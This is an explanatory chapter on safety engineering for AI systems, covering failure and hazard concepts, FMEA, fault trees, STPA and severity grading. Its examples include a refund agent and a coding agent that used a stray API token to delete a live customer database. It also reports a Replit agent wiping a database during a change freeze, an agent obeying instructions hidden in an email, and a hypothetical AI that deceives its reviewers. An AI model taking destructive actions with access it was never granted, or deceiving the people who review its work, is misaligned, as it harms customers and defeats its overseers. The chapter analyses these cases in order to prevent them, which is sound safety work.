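# Safety engineering for AI systems: working out what a failure would do, causing failures on purpose, and deciding when it is reasonable to experiment

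## What it means for an AI system to fail safely or dangerously

Safety engineering is the practice of preventing accidents and limiting the damage from those that happen anyway. It is best known for its use in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where engineers work out in advance how a system could fail and what would follow. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI systems. Many of these systems are AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over several steps using tools such as a file editor or a database. Each request an agent sends to outside software is called a tool call. A mistaken tool call can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually does damage only when a person acts on it.

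AI failures vary widely in how much harm they do. A robot vacuum cleaner may miss a patch of floor behind the sofa, and its owner may never notice. A far more harmful failure happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with a login credential while working in a staging environment, a test version of the software that customers do not use. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a string of characters that serves as a key to an outside service. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live customer database. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find the records of people who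 had come to collect a car. Railway later recovered the data, as the AI Incident Database also records.

Both events are failures in the standard sense. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is a defect or disturbance that can lead to a failure, such as a worn wheel on the vacuum or the bad credential in the staging environment. A failure mode is a particular way of failing. A coding agent's failure modes include deleting the wrong volume and stopping halfway through the task.

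Thomas (2013) defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. PocketOS had a hazard before the agent did anything. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the token gave access to everything in the customer's account, it was stored on the user's machine, and Railway's API carried out deletions immediately with no way to undo them. A loss then required only a caller acting on a mistaken belief. A hazard can also exist without any failure, as when a working vacuum is parked at the top of a dark staircase.

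Severity is how bad the harm is if a failure happens, regardless of how likely the failure is. It depends heavily on what surrounds the system, as similar incidents show. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, an agent from the company Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that should have blocked all changes. A year later, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. PocketOS had much the same failure as in Antipov's case but got its data back, and the difference in lasting damage was due to the backups.

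Risk combines likelihood and severity, often as the expected cost of harm. Suppose the vacuum misses a patch on one run in five and each miss costs ten cents' worth of sweeping. The expected cost is two cents a run. Suppose also that an agent deletes a live database once in 10,000 tasks, at a cost of $500,000. Its expected cost is $50 a task, which is 2,500 times the vacuum's cost per run, even though the agent fails 2,000 times less often.

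### Risk and ignorance

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, uses these ideas to define safety. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if it is severe enough to pass some threshold, so the missed patch of floor doesn't count. Safety then means reducing both the risk of harms and the epistemic uncertainty about them. Epistemic uncertainty means not knowing the probabilities themselves, because we lack knowledge that we could in principle obtain. The definition comes from older engineering literature, and Varshney's contribution was to apply it to machine learning.

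The second half of the definition matters because the figure of one in 10,000 above was a guess. Nobody had measured how often a coding agent with a stray token deletes a live database. Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty. That works for a single bet, where a guessed one in 10,000 and a measured one in 10,000 justify the same stake. But designers rarely face a single bet. They can also run more tests or withhold the token, and those choices depend heavily on whether the true rate might be one in 100. A probability theorist can handle this by putting a distribution over the rate itself, but doing so preserves the distinction.

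Engineers of critical systems already judge how safe a system is separately from how confident anyone can be in that assessment. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls for both judgments about any such system. For example, engineers might claim with 95% confidence that an aircraft system's failure probability is below one in a billion per hour, which means they expect one such claim in twenty to be wrong.

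### How a low average error can hide danger

Developers commonly train a model by making its average error on a set of examples as small as they can. The quantity they minimise is

R(h) = (1/m) × [ L(h(x₁), y₁) + L(h(x₂), y₂) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ) ]

where h is the model, m is the number of training examples, x is an input, y is the right answer for it, and L is the loss, a penalty for the gap between the model's answer and the right one. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(h) is simply the share of wrong answers. As m grows, this average approaches the true average over all inputs from the same source. That is a real guarantee, and much of the success of machine learning rests on it.

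Average loss is also a narrow measure. Suppose a model that looks for tumours in medical scans is trained on 10,000 scans, ten of them of children. It gets all ten wrong and the rest right. Its average loss is 0.001, the same as that of a model whose ten errors fall at random. Varshney observes that when training examples are this scarce, the output depends on the built-in tendencies of the training method more than on the data.

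The same model may be wrong on nearly every scan at a children's hospital. The formula gives a guarantee only if the cases in use come from the same population as the training examples. Sometimes developers cannot find out which population their examples came from, and then, as Varshney notes, they cannot use the standard statistical corrections for a mismatch.

The loss L also doesn't measure how much harm a mistake does. It only compares an answer with the right answer, so a missed tumour and a needless follow-up appointment both count as 1. The harm may also depend on who the patient is, and therefore on x, but L depends on x only through the answer. Developers can put heavier weights on the worse mistakes, which helps a lot when there are few possible outcomes. It helps less for robots and vehicles, where Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, consider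 the outcomes so numerous that it is close to impossible to list them, let alone assign a loss to each.

Even a model with the lowest possible average loss may have an error rate far above its long-run average when a clinic runs it on only a handful of patients. Varshney argues that for such a clinic the largest error matters more than the mean.

Evaluations of agents have the same problem, whatever formula was used to train them. The usual benchmark score is the share of tasks an agent completes, which counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as equal failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They also built a separate safety score, which is one minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and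 the average severity when it does, with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. This score can still mislead, because an agent that breaks a rule at the highest severity in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that does so at the lowest severity in 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues recognize this, so they leave safety out of their overall average and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard limit.

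### Safety and reliability

Reliability is the probability that something meets its stated requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) argues that a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe, and its clearest example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the onboard software shut down the engines and the lander crashed. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but nobody had thought through how they would interact.

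Making a system more reliable can also make its failures more dangerous. The textbook chapter *Safety*, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve is made of less reliable material, but it is safer because the valve lets gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous.

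The PocketOS deletion resembles both examples. Railway's interface was reliable. It received a valid token and a well-formed request, and it carried out the deletion as it did for every such request. Railway later changed the interface so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, and the customer can undo them during that time. Like the relief valve, this change leaves an agent's mistake about as likely as before but makes it far less harmful.

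Aviation offers some evidence for putting safety effort into the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to match its safety requirements. The problems have come from requirements that missed a hazard or dealt with it badly. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, the designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in a single sensor. This finding may not carry over to AI, because aircraft software owes its record to slow, expensive checking against a specification, and learned models do not allow that kind of checking.

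### Why a learned model is harder to analyse than a valve

An analyst has much less to work with when assessing a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on data, than when assessing a relief valve or an ordinary program. A relief valve has a short specification (open above a certain pressure) and a few failure modes, such as sticking shut or leaking. Its maker can test thousands of identical copies and publish a failure rate. An ordinary program does not wear out, but a reviewer can compare its code with a written description of what it should do.

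A learned model has no full specification. Its developers trained it on examples because nobody could write down the rule, and *Safety* remarks that it may be impossible even to say what a correct answer is. Since a failure is a departure from requirements, people can disagree about whether the model has failed at all. General-purpose models make this worse, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, because their developers do not know which products will use them. The hazards lie in those products and their surroundings, so most of the hazard analysis falls to whoever builds the product.

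The model also can't be broken down into parts with known failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers understand so little about how a learned model works in detail that they must test it from the outside, with random inputs or deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They judge that such tests deliver "very low confidence". The model may well be safe enough, but a good test result still leaves a lot of epistemic uncertainty.

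A learned model's errors can be harder to notice than a burst pipe or a crashed program, because a wrong answer often has the same form and fluency as a right one. Such an error is a silent failure, one that produces a plausible result and no error message. The request that deleted the PocketOS database was properly authenticated, and Abdelwahab notes that Railway's interface treated it like a request from a routine deployment script. Asking the model what went wrong is also less informative than taking apart a broken valve. When the founder of PocketOS asked the agent what had happened, it produced a fluent confession that included the sentence "I guessed instead of verifying." Live Science cautions that such text follows patterns in the training data and the conversation, so it is weak evidence about what caused the deletion.

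A system with a learned model inside it can still be safe. *Safety* recommends treating every model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do little harm. Agents are often run in a sandbox, a closed test environment that should keep their actions from reaching the real world. A staging environment is not always a sandbox. The one at PocketOS was a separate copy of the software, but the agent working in it could reach a token that gave access to the live system.

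### The order of work

Safety engineers divide their work into different numbers of steps. *Safety* lists four, and Bloomfield and Rushby list eight. Six steps are enough for an AI system that may one day act on its own, and the PocketOS case shows what each would have contributed.

The first step is tracing, which means following a possible failure through to the people it would hurt, here from a mistaken deletion to a customer at a rental desk with no booking. Tracing produces a list of failure modes and their consequences. Grading ranks that list by severity so that the designers know which failures deserve expensive tests. Provoking means causing those failures on purpose under controlled conditions, for example by giving the agent a broken credential in a sandbox and watching what it does next. Estimating uses the counts of what went wrong in the tests to calculate a failure rate and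 its uncertainty.

In the limiting step, designers multiply the failure rate by the severity. If the product is too high, or the rate too uncertain, they narrow what the agent may do, perhaps by giving it an access token that works only for the test project. They then release the system in stages, giving it more users or more freedom as evidence accumulates.

When real use reveals failures that nobody traced, engineers take them back to the start of the analysis. They do the same with any safeguards they add. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system that engineers add to protect an aircraft's electronics. This system can fail too, and the engineers must then analyse the hazards it introduces.

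## Tracing how a failure turns into harm

Engineers have three main methods for tracing how a failure could hurt someone. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part of a system could fail and work forward to the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from a harm and work backward to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they look for actions that would be unsafe in some situation even if every part were working. All three need only a description of the system, so designers can use them before building anything.

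The methods are easier to compare using an invented example, a small online shop that sells kitchen goods and uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's email, looks up the order, and decides whether the shop's policy allows a refund. If it does, the agent makes a tool call to a payment service, which sends the money. The agent then emails the customer. A separate program, the spending check, compares each refund with the order record and blocks any that don't match.

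### Working forward from each part

FMEA is the oldest of the three. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, dates it to 1949 but notes that published accounts disagree about the year and the organisation that developed it. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes a generic version in six steps. Analysts first list what the system is supposed to do, then the ways each part or function could fail, the causes of each failure mode, and its effects, both locally and on the whole system. Next they give each failure mode three scores and multiply them. Finally they propose remedies, usually starting with the highest products.

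The scores commonly run from 1 to 10. Alongside severity (S), the analysts score occurrence (O), which is how likely the failure is, and detection (D), which is how hard it is to notice in time. A high detection score is therefore bad news. AI systems tend to earn high ones because, as Ranjith (2026) points out, their failures are often silent. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number. A short FMEA for the refund agent might look like this:

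| Part | Failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Follows an instruction hidden in an email | Money goes to a stranger's account | 7 | 3 | 7 | 147 |
| Language model | Mistakes a question about returns for a refund request | Shop pays a customer who is keeping the goods | 4 | 5 | 6 | 120 |
| Reply email | Contains another customer's address | Stranger learns where a customer lives | 7 | 2 | 8 | 112 |
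| Order lookup | Returns an out-of-date record | Shop pays for goods that never came back | 4 | 3 | 7 | 84 |
| Payment service | Pays but reports a timeout, so the agent tries again | Shop pays twice | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |

The hidden instruction ranks highest. One remedy is to restrict the payment service to refunding the card that paid for the order. The same trick would then send money to the buyer, so the team might lower the severity score from 7 to 4, which would bring the product down to 84. The occurrence score would stay at 3 because the model is as easy to fool as before.

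The table should also have rows for human and organisational failures. The version of FMEA in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) covers these, such as an unclear path for passing a problem to someone with authority, as well as tool failures such as timeouts and changed interfaces. At the shop, the agent might correctly flag a suspicious refund for human review, but nobody knows whose job the review is.

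FMEA is thorough because analysts examine every part, including those nobody was worried about. I doubt many designers would think of the address leak if they started by asking how a refund agent loses money. But examining the parts one at a time makes interactions between them hard to see. ReliaMag's *How to Perform FMEA*, a trade guide, lists gaps in covering interaction failures among the method's limitations and recommends pairing it with fault trees. The last row of the table describes such a failure. For the shop to pay twice, the payment service must report a false timeout, the agent must try again, and the service must accept the repeat, but the table gives this whole sequence one line and one occurrence score.

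### Working backward from a harm

Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived fault tree analysis in 1962, and Boeing then applied it to the Minuteman nuclear missile. At the top of the tree is the event that the analysts want to prevent. Below it are gates. An OR gate passes a failure upward if any of its inputs happens, and an AND gate does so only if all of them happen. At the bottom are basic events, which the analysts do not break down further. Here is a tree with two branches for the refund agent:

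```
The shop pays a refund that it does not owe
└─ OR
   ├─ The shop pays a false claim
   │  └─ AND
   │     ├─ A1  The agent accepts a false claim
   │     └─ A2  The spending check lets the refund through
   └─ The shop pays a valid claim twice
      └─ AND
         ├─ B1  The payment service pays but reports a timeout
         ├─ B2  The agent sends the request again
         └─ B3  The payment service treats the repeat as new
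```

In *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025), a cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. The minimal cut sets here are A1 with A2, and B1 with B2 and B3. Designers can block a cut set by making any one of its events impossible. If the payment service gives each refund a unique number and ignores repeats, B3 can't happen, however many times the agent retries.

The tree can also be used to calculate the probability of a wrong refund. Suppose that the agent accepts a false claim in 2% of all requests, and the spending check misses one in ten of these. The left-hand route has a probability of 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. Suppose also that 1% of requests are valid claims on which the payment service pays but reports a timeout, that the agent tries again half the time, and that the service accepts one repeat in five. That gives 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.001. A claim cannot be both false and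 valid, so the two probabilities add up to 0.003, or three wrong refunds in every thousand requests.

The first multiplication is correct only if the spending check catches false claims that got past the agent as often as it catches other false claims. That is doubtful, because the agent and the check both read the order record. If the record wrongly shows that a kettle was returned, both will approve the refund. Suppose wrong records cause half of the agent's mistakes and the check misses all of those. The probability becomes 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.011, more than five times the earlier figure.

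In the tree, a wrong record would be a single event feeding both sides of an AND gate, so when a claim is false, the wrong record alone is enough to cause the loss. Engineers call this a single point of failure, and IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* lists finding such points as one of the method's main uses. The FMEA table also included the out-of-date record but ranked it fourth of five, because its row didn't show that the shop's only safeguard depended on the same record. The shop could fix this single point of failure by having the spending check read the warehouse's own scans of returned parcels.

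A fault tree covers only the harm at the top. The leaked address does not appear in this one and would need its own tree. *Safety* therefore suggests alternating between forward and backward analysis, for example by using FMEA to find a hazard and then working backward to find its other possible causes.

### Actions that are unsafe although nothing is broken

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars halted Washington state's ferries. The rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars on board. Tow trucks had to pull them ashore, even though nothing in the devices or the ferries had broken.

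Leveson introduced STPA for such cases in *Engineering a Safer World*. STPA treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. At the shop, one loss is money and another is a customer not getting a refund the shop owes. Both can follow from the same hazard, in which the shop has paid a customer more or less than it owes. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and systems give commands to which others, and what information comes back. The shop's manager sets the policy for the agent, and the agent sends commands to the payment service. The agent receives emails, order records and the payment service's responses.

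The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. The context is essential. Leveson and Thomas use the example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, which should engage on landing but could cause a crash if they engaged during takeoff. They list four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and each has a counterpart at the shop:

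| Kind of unsafe action | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent issues no refund although the warehouse has the returned goods | Customer goes without money that the shop owes |
| Wrongly given | The agent issues a refund after the customer's bank has already reversed the payment | Shop pays twice |
| Badly timed | The agent issues a refund before the warehouse has opened the parcel | Shop pays for a box with a brick in it |
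| Wrong duration | During a recall of faulty kettles, the agent approves all kettle claims automatically, and continues for a month after the recall ends | Shop pays for kettles that work |

The last kind applies only to actions that go on for some time, so the example uses a recall rather than a single refund, which is over as soon as it happens. Stopping the recall too early would also be unsafe, because some owners of faulty kettles would get nothing.

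STPA is meant for problems like the bank reversal. A customer whose parcel has not arrived emails the shop and also asks the bank for the money back. The bank reverses the payment. The agent then reads a genuine complaint, finds no refund on the order, and issues one as the policy requires, so the customer is paid twice. No part has failed, so an FMEA analyst has no failure mode to enter in the table. An analyst could add a third branch to the fault tree to cover this case, but would have to think of the bank first.

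In the fourth step, the analysts work out why an unsafe action might happen. Often the controller's process model, its picture of the situation, is wrong. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things a controller needs for adequate control: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to affect the system, a way to observe it, and a model of how it works. The refund agent fails on observation because the bank sends its notices to the accounts department and the agent cannot read them.

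Dobbe applies the same conditions to a much more serious case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly on the basis of an automated risk classification. According to Dobbe, the system acted on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not model what a false accusation would do to a family. A more accurate classifier would have fixed only some of these problems.

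Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. I would put less weight on this claim than on the examples, because developers are not the best judges of their own method. The examples show that accidents in which no part breaks are common enough to need their own method of analysis.

### Turning an unsafe action into a rule

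An analysis is only useful if it changes the design. To prevent the bank reversal failure, the agent must not issue a refund while a bank dispute is open. The shop could put that rule in the agent's instructions, but the model might not follow it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter approach, in which software outside the agent intercepts each tool call and blocks it if it breaks a rule.

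Doshi and colleagues give the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. To anticipate such failures, Doshi and colleagues list everyone the agent affects, what each person values, and the loss that would violate each value. For privacy, the loss is a leak of private information. They derive requirements from these losses, then turn the requirements into rules precise enough for a program to enforce. For example, no email may contain details that are private to someone other than the recipient, and the agent must email each attendee once after every change to an event.

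Each rule can block an action, require one, allow one without approval, or make the agent ask a person first. At the shop, the software could block any refund to a card that did not pay for the order and require a check for open bank disputes before every payment. It could allow refunds under $50 once the warehouse has scanned the parcel, and send the rest to an employee.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the calendar agent, using a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the program quickly found sequences that put private data in an outside email. It found none after the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This result is stronger than a low failure rate in tests, but it applies only to the formal model. In real use, the rules depend on labels that mark each piece of data as private or public,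 and a wrong label would let a leak through. The researchers planned to build software that enforces the rules on a working agent, but had not yet done so.

### Adapting the methods to learned models

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that FMEA and fault trees are the wrong tools for AI. Engineers designed them for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measured rates. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from the design and will recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design. For example, the refund agent's fault tree used a 2% rate for accepting false claims. But a fraudster who finds wording that works can send the same email a thousand times, which makes the 2% figure irrelevant.

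I think this is a good objection to the probabilities in a fault tree but a weaker one to its structure. The wrong order record makes both the agent and the spending check fail, whatever the probabilities are. Khlaaf also accepts FMEA for defects in individual components, as part of a broader analysis of the whole system.

One response has been to apply FMEA to the process that produces a model rather than to the finished model. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divides machine learning into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and lists failure modes and known remedies for each. For example, data that arrives late can leave a model trained on the wrong season, so whoever requests the data should specify when to collect it. The shop could have this problem if it tuned its agent on emails from the spring, because in December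 many people return gifts that someone else paid for. For a model that continues to learn after release, the paper's remedy is to turn that learning off, because nobody has tested what the model will learn.

The template gives teams a checklist. Schmitt and colleagues did not show that teams who use it build safer models, and they left even a worked demonstration of its benefits to later research. Several of them work at Torc, a self-driving truck company, which says the lead author's favourite benefit is that the template gives machine learning engineers and safety engineers a shared language.

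A year later Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The ML FMEA in Action*, reported lessons from using the method, with examples from self-driving vehicles and humanoid robots. They added a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the whole system's hazards before collecting any data. They also added a step for creating the correct answers or rewards that the model learns from. The traditional criteria for scoring severity, occurrence and detection had proved ambiguous for machine learning, so they wrote new ones. The need for Step Zero supports part of Khlaaf's argument, since a team that starts from the data pipeline can do every step well and still build a model for a task that is dangerous in itself.

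STPA had the opposite gap. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts, and only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. A learned model may fail because of its data or training, and an analysis of operation alone will not find that cause. Qi and colleagues therefore extended the control structure to cover each stage of development and the layers inside the model, and tried this on an automatic emergency brake.

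In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three very different systems to test how broadly it could be used. The first was a linear regression model in the Netherlands that warns doctors when a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis. The second was a Canadian project in which a reinforcement-learning system, which learns by trial and reward, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. The third was a group of text-to-image models that artists use to make storyboards. This work produced a set of guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

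The four steps of STPA still applied, with changes. The list of losses now included privacy and, for the artists, creativity and diversity. The control structure also became less fixed. The sepsis model is meant to advise doctors, but if a hospital requires them to act on every warning, the model in effect controls them. Even if the model does well when tested alone for accuracy, a doctor could still misunderstand a warning and misdiagnose a baby.

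PHASE also covers problems that arise because the system changes after the analysis, which STPA analysts do not usually consider. The insulin system adapts its dosing as it runs, and developers retrain and update image models. The refund agent can change too. If the supplier updates the underlying language model and the new version approves more refunds for vague complaints, the shop's analysis is out of date even though nobody at the shop has changed anything.

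The three cases are good evidence that people can carry out STPA on learned models, but weaker evidence of how many of the hazards it finds. The lead author carried out each analysis and checked the hazards against published research and with experts, but did not run another method for comparison. None of the three systems was an AI agent.

### The trouble with multiplying scores

The scores in an FMEA are ordinal, meaning they only give an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad. Multiplying such scores is unsound because the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to number the categories. In the table above, the misread question scored 120 and the leaked address 112. If the team renumbers its severity scale so that 7 becomes 8, keeping every category in the same order, the leaked address scores 8 × 2 × 8 = 128 and overtakes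 the misread question, even though nothing about the shop has changed.

The occurrence score is also hard to set when there is no experience to base it on. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) works through a case in which an AI system learns to deceive the people who review its outputs. It rates severity as catastrophic, detection as extremely unlikely, and occurrence as "low but non-zero". A team could reasonably score that occurrence as 1 or 3, and choosing 3 would triple the product of the three scores.

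Defenders reply that the number is only for deciding what to look at first. *Safety* similarly says that rough categories such as "unlikely" and "severe" are usually enough to pick out the urgent hazards. I find this convincing for scores as far apart as 147 and 48, but not at all for 120 and 112. It is therefore fairly safe to use the number to sort failures into a few broad groups, but risky to fix only those that score above 115.

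*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) also reviews attempts to make the risk priority number less subjective, some with fuzzy logic and others with machine learning models that predict it. A model trained on past scores may well be more consistent than a committee, but consistency doesn't make it valid to multiply the scores. The tailored criteria in the ML FMEA don't make it valid either.

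Another option is to decide by severity class. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapted FMEA to sort the findings of automatic monitors on an agent system that audits accounts. In 220 test runs on synthetic documents, their rules sent 243 "critical" findings to people and 10,210 lesser ones to automatic tracking. This left people with far less to review, but it is unclear whether they saw the right findings, because the monitors could not distinguish documents with deliberately planted errors from clean ones. Boston and colleagues attribute this to defects in how the system's parts fitted together, which obscured everything else.

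### Hazards that nobody thinks of

An FMEA, fault tree or STPA contains only what someone thought to include. *Safety* concedes that no technique can guarantee a complete list and these methods cannot replace expertise and creativity.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argue that people could have foreseen most unanticipated problems but did not look for them. They used a language model to help them apply STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the app, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing all the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

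This answers much of the objection, but someone must still decide later which of the 50 hazards matter. For their demonstration, Hong and colleagues designed safeguards against poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and users having no way to withdraw consent, but not against sending hikers out in dangerous conditions. That omission is excusable because they were illustrating a method, not releasing an app, but a busy team with a list of 50 hazards could easily make the same choice for a real app.

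A language model used to carry out the analysis can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that performs STPA with a language model. The hazards it identifies include emailing a report with unresolved errors and using a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis.

Other defenders rely more on formal structure and on using several analysts. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal pattern for writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can see which combinations are missing. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts with different backgrounds work separately and then compare their lists. The overlap between lists also helps estimate how many hazards remain unfound. If two teams each find 40 hazards and share 38, there are probably few left, at least of the kind that either team would think of, whereas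 if they share only ten, there are probably many more.

### Systems without a fixed list of functions

FMEA begins with a list of what the system is supposed to do. A general-purpose model has no such list, since people use it to write poems, summarise contracts and run databases. Khlaaf concludes that evaluating the risks of such a model is intractable without a defined set of operating conditions, because the model has too many possible uses and each brings its own hazards.

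STPA has a similar problem because its analysts must decide where the system ends. When Rismani and colleagues studied the image models, they found that "use of the platform" was too vague a boundary to show who could control what. They instead drew the boundary around making and publishing one output, such as a storyboard. They could then identify specific controls: the artist's prompt, the safety filters, and the decision to publish.

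The defenders therefore propose analysing the product instead of the model. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a single task because, they argue, nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. Khlaaf wants developers to state an operating domain, the conditions and tasks for which the system is meant to work, and to assess hazards within it. This is sensible, but it concedes most of the objection. The general-purpose model still lacks a complete analysis, and the analysis of a product holds only if the product stays within the tasks and conditions it covers.

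An analyst listing the tools of the coding agent at PocketOS would not have listed the stray access token, because nobody had given it to the agent. The refund agent is easier to analyse because it can do only three things: look up an order, request a refund and send an email. If the shop later lets it run its own code, perhaps to handle a spreadsheet, the analysts will have to add everything that the code can reach.

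## Grading how bad a failure would be

Tracing can reveal dozens of possible failures, and a team may have only enough money to investigate a few. The team therefore gives each failure a severity grade, which rates the harm it could do on a scale of a few levels. In established safety engineering, the grade also determines how rare the failure must be, how strictly engineers must build and test the parts that could cause it, and how independent the checkers must be from the developers.

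### What a grade decides

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts aircraft failures into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. A catastrophic failure would usually destroy the aircraft and kill many people. Under the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure's class determines how deeply manufacturers should analyse it. European rules limit each catastrophic failure to an average of once per billion flight hours, according to the aviation training firm Sassofia (2024). Rabanser and colleagues give the same target for the FAA.

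The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from an overall target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. It assumes that about 100 different failures in a large aircraft could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁷ / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. If airlines flew 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 25 years, a failure at this limit would have about a 7% chance of happening at least once in those 75 million hours. Sassofia explains that engineers must also assume any single part can fail on any flight, however low the probability, so they cannot argue that a sensor is too reliable to need a backup.

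Factories use safety integrity levels (SILs) for protective functions such as emergency shutdowns. The IEC (2022), the international body behind the main standard, defines safety integrity as the probability that a safety system does its job. For a function needed at most once a year, the equipment manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs lists a limit of one dangerous failure in 10 demands at SIL 1. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

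The severity of an accident affects how often a company will tolerate it, and therefore how reliable the safeguard must be. Suppose a chemical reactor overheats once every ten years, and an automatic shutdown is meant to prevent an explosion. If an explosion would kill several workers, the company might tolerate one every 10,000 years. The shutdown could then fail at most once in 1,000 overheatings, which is safety integrity level (SIL) 3. If the worst outcome were a ruined batch, the company might tolerate one every 100 years, and SIL 1 would be enough.

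A higher level often requires spare hardware. According to Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a manufacturer's guide to the machinery standard, a component whose failures are harmless or detected 60% to 90% of the time reaches only SIL 1 by itself. It reaches SIL 2 if the system can survive one fault, and SIL 3 if it can survive two.

The failure rates apply only to random hardware faults. To guard against mistakes in specifications and programs, the standard also ties each level to development methods, as the software company itemis explains. So "SIL 3 software" is software that engineers specified, designed and checked by SIL 3 methods, whether or not they have measured how often it fails.

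Carmakers have their own standard, ISO 26262, with levels from A to D. Engineers choose the level by considering how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. If an AI agent works unattended, the harm from a fault would be hard to avoid because nobody is there to step in.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that developers cannot get from everyday reliability to critical reliability by trying harder with the same methods. In critical systems, the grade also determines how independent the checking must be from the development, in both its techniques and the organisation that does it. Nobody can check a learned model against a full specification, so a high grade usually requires a safeguard outside the model, such as a simple, thoroughly tested program that can block its actions.

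The grade applies to a particular use of a model. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific aircraft. Similarly, a language model might need little testing before it drafts emails that a person reads before sending, but a great deal before it is allowed to delete records from a live database.

### Two scales for harm from AI

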